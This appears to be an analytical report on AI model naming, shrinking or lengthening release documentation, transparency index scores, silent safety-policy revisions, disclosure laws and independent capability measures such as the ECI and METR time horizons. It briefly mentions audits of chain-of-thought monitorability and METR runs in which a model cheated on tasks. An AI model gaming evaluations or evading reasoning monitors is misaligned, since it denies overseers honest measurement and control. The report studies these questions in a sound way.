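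A tier name describes a model's place in the range at one moment. OpenAI called Sol its flagship in June 2026, but gave its next flagship a new name, Astra, in September. By November it was selling both a GPT-6.2 Astra and a GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI had kept the name Sol, as it said it would, but the name no longer referred to its best model.

Anthropic's tiers rise from Haiku through Sonnet to Opus, and in 2026 it added a "Mythos class" above them. The level of capability each tier name indicates also changes over time. On the ECI, Claude Sonnet 5 matched Opus 4.7 less than 11 weeks after Opus 4.7 came out. Claude Opus 5 scored within a point of Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model on general sale, which had come out six weeks earlier.

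### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. The company says it separates the two because the model's skill at hacking and biology could cause serious harm. Anyone can buy Fable, but only approved organisations can get Mythos.

The safeguards in Fable 5 are separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they find one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In early data from Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5, and the two cost the same.

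The difference in safeguards between Fable and Mythos matters more on some benchmarks. After the September 2026 update, Anthropic reported scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to TechSpot. TechSpot linked the higher score to looser safety settings. The model is the same, so the five-point gap probably comes mostly from the safeguards and partly from chance. A buyer who relied on the Mythos score would overestimate how well Fable does on this test.

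The names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give outsiders useful information. OpenAI, by contrast, tested Astra's hacking skills without the public version's safeguards but called both versions GPT-6 Astra, so only readers of the accompanying text could tell them apart. Anthropic's naming is not entirely consistent, though. It planned to offer biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, which its announcement describes once as a form of Fable 5 and once as a form of Mythos 5.

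Safeguards can also change while the name stays the same. The change log of Anthropic's system card for the two models mentions "the prior version of these safeguards", which implies that Anthropic replaced that version after writing the card. Two people who tested "Fable 5" a few weeks apart may therefore have tested different systems.

### One name for several models

Some of the biggest improvements came without a new version number. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved model with the same name that October. The October model scored 4.3 points higher on the ECI, a larger gain than any step in the GPT-5 series. Some users called it "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", and Josh You of Epoch AI still used that name when he spoke to Transformer.

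| Name | Earlier snapshot | Later snapshot | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 | −4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2024 | +4.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | November 2024 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | May 2025 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | June 2025 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | August 2026 | +5.9 |

The estimates for older models are imprecise, so the two declines may not be real. Even so, "Gemini 2.5 Pro" referred to three different models within three months, so a review from May might not apply to the model available in June.

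None of these were silent updates, which developers make without telling anyone. Each snapshot had its own date or identifier, so a careful programmer could tell them apart. Chat app users usually have less choice and get whichever version the company is running. Silent updates are also hard to prove from outside. If a developer made a model three points worse, a test the size of GPQA Diamond would probably not reveal the change, because chance can move a score by about as much.

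Dated identifiers help with this problem, but they have become less common in Epoch's records. Epoch tested GPT-5.4 as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" and Claude Opus 4.5 as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". For their successors it lists only "gpt-5.5" and "claude-opus-4-6". The developer may still keep an undated identifier fixed to one version, or offer a dated alternative that Epoch didn't use. But the user has to trust the developer's documentation on whether the model stays the same, because an undated identifier doesn't distinguish one version from the next.

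### "Preview" and "experimental"

The label "preview" can mean an unfinished model. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 135.8 in September 2024, and the full o1 scored 142.7 three months later. That seven-point gap is bigger than any step between neighbouring GPT-5 or Opus models.

In other cases the label describes who can use a model. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 as a "limited preview" to a small group of partners from 26 June 2026. It said that the US government had asked it to start this way, and it also wanted to find out whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work. General release followed on 9 July (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview was also limited to selected organisations. Anthropic said its successor, Mythos 5, was comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, so the addition of a 5 to the name did not mean a large gain in ability.

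Google has used labels such as "experimental" and "preview" so freely that outsiders can learn little from them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" on 25 March 2025 and as a "preview" six days later, and Epoch counts both as the same version. Epoch also tested Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, under identifiers ending in "preview", so the label did not mean that Google would release a finished version before the next model. Customers may reasonably take "preview" as a warning that a model could change or be withdrawn, but they can't infer from it how good the model is.

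### Do the names hide disappointing models?

Critics suspect that developers use names to disguise small steps or failures. GPT-4.5 is their best example. Epoch thinks it was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, and You told Transformer he believed OpenAI was alarmed to find it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Both are inferring this from outside OpenAI. If they are right, the lower number fairly described what customers got, but it also hid that a much more ambitious project had fallen short.

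The opposite complaint is that GPT-5's name was too grand. Wildeford's *GPT-5*, written soon after the launch, reported a consensus among evaluators he trusted that the improvement was incremental. The mathematician Daniel Litt, for example, noticed little difference in mathematical work. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points above o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before, but 12.4 points above GPT-4.5 and 20.6 above the last GPT-4o snapshot. People who had used only GPT-4o in ChatGPT therefore got a much larger upgrade than those who had used o3, so whether the name exaggerated the improvement depends a good deal on which model the customer had used before.

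Developers can reply that frequent updates have no natural numbering. A huge new pre-training run is a clear event to name a model after, whereas post-training can improve a model every few weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. A developer releasing models at that pace can't easily match each version number to the size of the improvement, especially when two editions of an independent index differ by almost a point on the size of one step. Osmani's *Notes on GPT-5.6 "Sol"* praises OpenAI for choosing 5.6 over 6.0, because a higher number would have reduced trust in the company if the model had behaved like the previous generation.

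The snapshots are also evidence against the critics. Anthropic kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a snapshot that gained 4.3 points, and a company trying to make small steps look large probably wouldn't have done that. Confusion and haste explain the choice better than strategy does.

A developer knows whether a release comes from a new pre-training run, further training of the old model or a change of settings, and could disclose this in one sentence. OpenAI says the number in a model's name indicates its "generation" and calls GPT-5.6 Sol a "next-generation model", but doesn't explain what makes a generation. It may want to protect trade secrets or avoid awkward comparisons.

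There is little evidence on either side. Commentators mostly argue from single launches, and two series of models from two companies are a small sample. A better study would cover every release from many developers, including minor updates, and have people rate the change in each model's name before seeing how its performance changed. Even that would show only how well names track progress, not why a company chose them.

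### What to check instead

The exact identifier is the most useful thing to record with any test result, along with the test date, the reasoning effort and whether the model ran in an app or through the API. A date in the identifier usually marks the version rather than the launch. Anthropic released "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" on 24 November, more than three weeks after the date in its name.

A model's knowledge cut-off, the latest date its training data covers, can help show whether the developer trained a new model from scratch. A much later cut-off suggests new pre-training. An unchanged cut-off is consistent with further training of the same base model, though a developer could also train a new model on old data. The published cut-off is a better guide than the date the model gives when asked, since models often give wrong information about themselves.

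A model's price can hint at its size. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood notes that GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times as much as GPT-4o, and thinks this probably reflected a much bigger model. But companies also set prices to win customers. Anthropic charged less than half as much for Mythos 5 as for Mythos Preview, although Mythos 5 was at least as good in most cases.

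A sudden change in speed may mean that the model behind a name has changed, or only the hardware. OpenAI, for example, planned to offer the same GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second.

Change logs are more direct evidence, provided readers check what each entry covers. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic recorded that it had corrected the alignment risk in a summary from "low" to "very low", to match the rest of the Fable and Mythos system card. That entry describes a change to the document, and customers can't infer from it whether the model had changed. A company that depends on a model can regularly rerun its own set of test tasks, with enough repetitions to distinguish a real change from chance.

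## Has release documentation become thinner?

Even customers who know exactly which model a name refers to still need to find out how the developer built it and tested it for dangers. This information belongs in the developer's system cards, technical reports and safety policies. Companies' scores on the best-known measure of transparency fell sharply in 2025, but some of these documents are now as long as a short book.

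### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on transparency since 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that they wanted to give people a way to judge whether developers become more or less open over time. The Index consists of 100 questions about each company's flagship model, and the company earns a point for every question on which it discloses enough. The questions cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, as well as its abilities and risks and what happens after release.

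The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, when the researchers relied on what ten companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports about themselves, and the average rose to 58. Much of the rise came from this cooperation. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that developers released new information relevant to 16.6 of the questions on average. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then reported a fall to 40.7.

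Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, and six of them in all three.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | — | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | — | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
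| Writer | — | 56 | 72 | +16 |

Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

### How much of the fall is real?

The averages for 2024 and 2025 cover different sets of companies. The five companies that took part only in 2024 averaged a little over 60, while the four newcomers in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22. The fall is much smaller among companies that took part in both years.

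| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in that year's edition | 58 | 40.7 | −17 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −2 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 49.6 | 38.4 | −11 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore came from the change in which companies the researchers scored.

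Some of the remaining fall may come from how the researchers gathered information. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the answers themselves. Reports the researchers compiled scored about half as much as those companies wrote, partly because an outsider can't find unpublished facts such as how a company organises its staff. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. On six questions where an outsider could easily see whether a company had published something, such as a change log, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. So the method and the companies' secrecy probably both contribute.

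The researchers also changed most of the questions in 2025, keeping nine, adapting 36 and adding 55. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they tightened the requirements for several questions so that companies would have to disclose something useful. A company could once earn a point with a general description of what its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Some questions became easier, because a company now has to name only its five largest data sources of each kind instead of all of them. A score on the old questions can't be converted into a score on the new ones, and a six-point fall could come entirely from harder questions.

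The clearest evidence of a real decline is information that companies used to disclose and no longer do. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and how much computing power it used, although it remained one of the highest-scoring companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card had a full paragraph on how the company detects and bans people who break its rules. Wan and colleagues found much less on this in the system card for o3, the model they scored in 2025.

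Other examples in their list are less convincing. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 chips to train an earlier model. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million hours of chip time, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial loss, but the new figure is more useful for estimating how much computing power the training took. Mistral lost a point because its flagship model was no longer available to download, but this was a change of business strategy that Mistral made openly.

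The five large developers in the last row of the table all lost points, while IBM and Writer gained many, so the questions could be answered. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much a company values it. IBM published the cost of one of its models, about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. But that model is small, and IBM sells to businesses that want to know where the data came from. A frontier developer might lose much more than IBM by answering the same questions.

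The large developers gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google argued that rivals could work out its methods from the amount of computing power and other details, and that details of its training data could help someone poison that data. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Like OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, withholding information for these reasons is strategic vagueness, but it doesn't imply that the models are weak.

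The 2025 edition covers models that the companies and researchers selected in May 2025, so it can't show whether documentation has improved since. Its results may also appear under a later date without a new assessment. For example, Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a separate annual report on the whole field, repeats the fall from 58 to 40, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

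### Longer documents

The original proposal for model cards was for documents of one or two pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that summarises these documents, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, which would take most people about two hours to read. Of the 22 model and system cards that Campsie and colleagues had collected by September 2026, it was OpenAI's longest, but Anthropic's were the longest on average.

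Campsie and colleagues put the average system card at about 30,700 words. At that average, all 22 documents would total about 675,000 words, but the reported total is 476,000, so the average presumably leaves out some of the shorter model cards. The average also depends heavily on which companies are in the collection, since some developers report dozens of tests and others only a handful.

xAI has improved its documentation since 2025, when it scored 14 out of 100 on the Index, tied with Midjourney for the lowest score. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. xAI started from a very low level, but its improvement is evidence that not every developer is documenting less.

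Developers have also begun to document new subjects, such as whether a person or another AI system can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, credits Google with detailed results for its Gemini 4 Argon model. OpenAI disclosed a notable decline in monitorability for Astra. However, the three companies don't measure the same thing, and the auditors found that Anthropic's definitions differ enough from the others' to hinder comparison. The audit's scores are rough, because only the top and bottom of its five-point scale were defined and two of the paper's authors did the scoring.

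None of this restores the information that developers have stopped publishing about how they make their models. The Astra card is long, but only three short paragraphs cover data and training. The 2025 Index shows the same imbalance across the industry. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

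Documentation can also be incomplete for models that people can download. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on such models, dating from 2020 to 2026. Only one report disclosed all three of the training data mixture, the quantity of data and the computing power. The reports contained 73 claims of something new in a model's design or training. Developers tested only 19 of these by comparing otherwise matched models with and without the new feature.

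These reports have always been thin on controlled tests. Among reports that claimed something new, two of six from 2020 to 2022 included at least one such test, as did five of ten from 2024 and three of eight from 2025. Türkoğlu found no clear trend, but with so few reports, a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed. AI models classified the reports, and a script checked that the passages they quoted appeared in the reports, but not that the passages were interpreted correctly.

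### What developers reveal about dangerous tests

A long safety section can still lack the details a reader needs to judge it. STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its items include how many questions a test had, how human experts scored, and which safeguards were active. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied it to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

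The number of applicable criteria varied from test to test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risks. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. For a virology test, Google gave confidence intervals, which OpenAI and Anthropic didn't, but omitted the human expert scores that both of them reported.

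That omission made Google's results hard to interpret. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. When the researchers added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, the experts had answered a harder version than Gemini had, so the comparison favors Gemini. Even so, readers would worry more about a model that matches experts than about one that has only improved on its predecessor.

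OpenAI's choice of test format had a similar effect in its report. On a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so there appeared to be no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The misleading impression was probably accidental, because OpenAI had disclosed the format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

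Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure. Even if most of a test like this must stay private, a developer could publish one question with the dangerous parts redacted, as OpenAI has done elsewhere.

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman has made the broader complaint that the results developers report often don't support their conclusions about safety. The STREAM comparison provides some evidence for this. None of the three developers fully described how it had tried to get the best performance out of its model, and a model can look harmless if the testers don't try hard enough. The developers also didn't specify what results would have disproved their conclusions, so readers can't tell whether a bad result would have changed a developer's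 decision to release its model or only how it explained that decision.

The comparison does not cover the newer, longer cards of 2026, and the three developers had written their reports before STREAM existed. All three researchers had helped create the checklist they were applying. But the choice of reports favours the developers, because the researchers picked three of the most detailed ones available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about these dangers to assess.

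### Late and missing documents

Three of the best-known complaints about missing documents concern models released within three weeks of each other in spring 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card. It said this was because the release was experimental, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card in April. The fuller report that STREAM examined is dated 27 June, 94 days after the first release.

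By then Google had replaced the March model with two newer versions under the same name, so people who used the original had very little documentation while it was current. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that British lawmakers scrutinised the delay because Google had publicly committed to release such documents. Calling a model "experimental" does little to justify late documentation when customers can already use the model, because a developer could keep the label and postpone the documentation for as long as it liked.

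Llama 4 is one of the clearest cases of a developer publishing less. Meta released it in April 2025 with a model card, which included figures on chips and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training, but no technical report. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harmful request that the company wanted the model to refuse, including help with crimes and unqualified medical advice. Wan and colleagues found no equivalent list for Llama 4 in any Meta publication. They also found that Meta no longer described the stages of training or the instructions it gave to people who produced training data.

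OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month without a system card. The company said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. This was partly fair, because GPT-4.1 scored about five points below OpenAI's o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But it scored almost the same as GPT-4.5, which did have a system card. If a card is meant to inform people about what a model can do, GPT-4.1 needed one as much as GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI may have reasoned that GPT-4.1 posed no risks it hadn't already tested for in stronger models, but that would be a better reason to publish a shorter card than to publish none.

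### Policies that change between versions

A developer can also make its documentation less informative by revising existing documents. Many system cards refer to a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. If the developer loosens the framework, a later model can pass more easily, and someone who reads only the new card may not notice the change.

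*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces individual commitments through every public version Zhu could find of 12 developers' frameworks. It identifies changes that mattered, such as a new threshold or a "must" that became a "may", and checks whether the company's own explanation of the revision would have alerted a reader to each one. Zhu counted 392 such changes in the eight revisions that came with an explanation.

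| What the company's explanation told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned only the general subject, or omitted the direction | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", combines the last two rows of the table. That standard is demanding, because a company that announces less prescriptive safeguard requirements has warned readers to look more closely, even if it hasn't listed every sentence it changed. The 30% is harder to excuse. xAI isn't in the table because it published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

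Across all 12 revisions Zhu examined, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By his strict standard, companies were silent about 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had concerned AI that could speed up research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Google DeepMind dropped both the factor of two and the dates in the new version, but described the thresholds as "sharpened" when announcing it. Without those details, hardly anyone could check the threshold against evidence, which an outsider could have tried to do before. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling external research and government access. In the next version, it made this discretionary and left the change out of its 12-item list of changes.

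In seven of the eight revisions, companies were more likely to be silent about weakened commitments than about strengthened ones. If they were equally likely to be silent about both, and the revisions were independent, a result at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of a bias, but not of a plan to deceive. Zhu suggests that the people who write these explanations may be enthusiastic about what they have added. Documents that promote a new policy tend to have this bias whether or not anyone intends it.

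The numbers depend on a lot of judgment. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases himself, and no other person checked the results independently. Two other Claude models agreed well with him on which changes mattered, but less well on whether a company had announced them fully or partly. Splitting one commitment into several also raises the count. When Zhu counted by section instead, the silent share fell from 64% to 49%.

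A simple remedy is to publish a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Its explanation of that revision left out 27 of the 86 changes, including the removal of a promise to maintain a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic knows how to produce a marked-up copy and could have done so here with little effort.

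Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced without giving them a new version number. Two of these replacements significantly changed a commitment. He did not study system cards, whose changes OpenAI and Anthropic record in logs, so his figures don't measure how often those cards change without notice.

### What the law requires

Developers used to publish all these documents voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required some of them since 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and publish a safety framework.

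The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any further training of an earlier model. Epoch AI's estimates would put GPT-4.5 above this threshold and the more capable GPT-5 below it. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and OpenAI published a system card for the model anyway, but the example shows how a developer could improve its models without triggering the duty. The Act also doesn't define a substantial modification, so a developer that releases an improved snapshot under an old name has to decide for itself whether the law requires a new report, at least until a court or regulator settles this.

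Under the Act, a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that a justification explains why the company changed its policy, but needn't list what changed. He proposes requiring a list of every important change and its direction. In his data, companies did not mention 60% of changes in the three revisions before the Act took effect and 67% in the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the Act's effect, but they show no sign that it has made explanations more complete.

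New York has passed its own law, the RAISE Act, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it can't explain any of the changes described here.

European Union rules direct much of the information to regulators instead of the public. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must send the EU's AI Office each update to their safety framework within five business days, with a list explaining how and why it changed. The Code only encourages them to consider publishing what they document. When Wan and colleagues wrote their paper, seven of the 13 companies in the Index had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had signed none. A developer could therefore be telling regulators more while telling the public less, and anyone who sees only the public documents would mistakenly conclude that it was disclosing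 less overall.

The EU's AI Act does require one important public document from developers, whether or not they have signed the Code. Since August 2025, they have had to publish a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model. Developers have been more secretive about training data than about any other subject throughout the Index's history, and Wan and colleagues expected the new requirement to raise future scores.

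Seven months later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) alleged in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries despite their legal obligation. This is an accusation by researchers, not a regulator's finding. Their review did show that the task is feasible. Four of the five summaries they assessed were good enough, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project Apertus, and small teams had written some of them. Those teams had far less to fear from copyright lawsuits and competitors than OpenAI or Google did, which may explain the difference in compliance better than the amount of work involved. The EU also couldn't impose penalties until 2 August 2026, so a company that delayed its summary until then risked criticism but not a fine.

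## Is progress rapid by measures that developers do not control?

The rapid-progress explanation depends on models having improved quickly. Release posts are poor evidence that they have, because developers choose which tests to include. Better evidence comes from organisations that choose their own tests, such as Epoch AI, METR (a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own) and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their results suggest very fast progress on tasks that a computer can mark, and slower progress in real work.

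### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from Ho and colleagues, who put models and benchmarks on the same scale. They predict a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

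Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. Their reference point is WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, which they give a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The predicted scores on WinoGrande are therefore σ(1.60), or 83%, for GPT-4 and σ(2.65), or 93%, for GPT-5. The gap is only ten points because the test is too easy for both models. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the same formula gives 3% for GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-5.

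The method can also compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy test and a new model scored 50% on a hard one. A third model, released between them, scored 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is 2 units above the easy test and 2 units below the hard one. The 50% scores put the old model level with the easy test and the new model level with the hard one, so the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one.

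In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs more overlap than this. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. One unit on this scale becomes about 24 points in Epoch's published index.

The index still relies on developers' own reports for some older benchmarks. If developers exaggerated those scores, the older models would look too capable and the index would understate progress since then. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make recent progress look too fast. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

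A single number is a reasonable summary because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings. This probably overstates how closely benchmarks agree on current models, since almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. The index can also hide important differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

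### The trend and the newest scores

Epoch AI estimated that the highest ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, Epoch estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The newest scores are above that trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. A rise of 14 points a year since GPT-5 would have put the best score at only about 168 by then. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is just one data point. Epoch's 90% intervals for leading models earlier in the year extended about three points either way, so part of the excess could be error.

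Epoch changed its statistical method in the same month. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch now estimates a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

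The blogger Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the formula above never produces exactly 100%, so someone has to choose a slightly lower number to stand in for a perfect score. On a test with a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. This choice will matter more as more models get perfect scores.

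The claim that progress sped up in 2024 is fairly well supported, but mainly for mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Progress was steady on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

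Ho and colleagues also found that progress on their scale became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. But when they simulated steady progress, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Their result is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the agreement between several measures is more convincing.

### How long a benchmark lasts

The ECI formula also gives an estimate of how quickly models should outgrow a benchmark. A model's score rises from 10% to 90% when its capability increases by about 4.4/α, where α is the benchmark's slope. For a benchmark with a slope of 4, that is 1.1 units, or about 26 points on the published index. The best models would take a little over three years to gain 26 points at the old pace of 8 points a year, and less than two years at 14 or 15 points a year. Benchmarks with steeper slopes saturate faster. Epoch AI says that benchmarks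 tend to saturate within one to three years, which fits this estimate.

Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. Epoch declared it saturated about 14 months later, in September 2026, after Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026.

OpenAI's access to many of FrontierMath's problems may have helped Astra a little. But Anthropic had no such arrangement with Epoch, and Claude Fable 5.1 still scored 87.8% on Tier 4 in OpenAI's table.

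Even people who study benchmarks closely can underestimate how soon one will saturate. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models. They suspected they had overestimated the difficulty, because their method gets little information from a benchmark when nearly every model scores close to zero. Tier 4 saturated nine months later.

### METR's time horizons

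METR records how long people take to do each task in a set, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, this time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, about a sixtyfold increase. METR later lowered its estimates for some recent models by up to 20%, which is small by comparison.

The time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, and the ECI implies a similar rate. Epoch found that a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. Their agreement is only partial confirmation of that rate, because both measures depend heavily on programming tasks.

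By the spring of 2026, METR had too few difficult tasks to measure the best models reliably. METR estimates the task length at which a model would fail half the time. If the model completes nearly everything it attempts, METR has to base that estimate on very few long tasks, or none. METR said in May that it considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The result is therefore almost useless for judging whether Sol was ahead of the trend or behind it.

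METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

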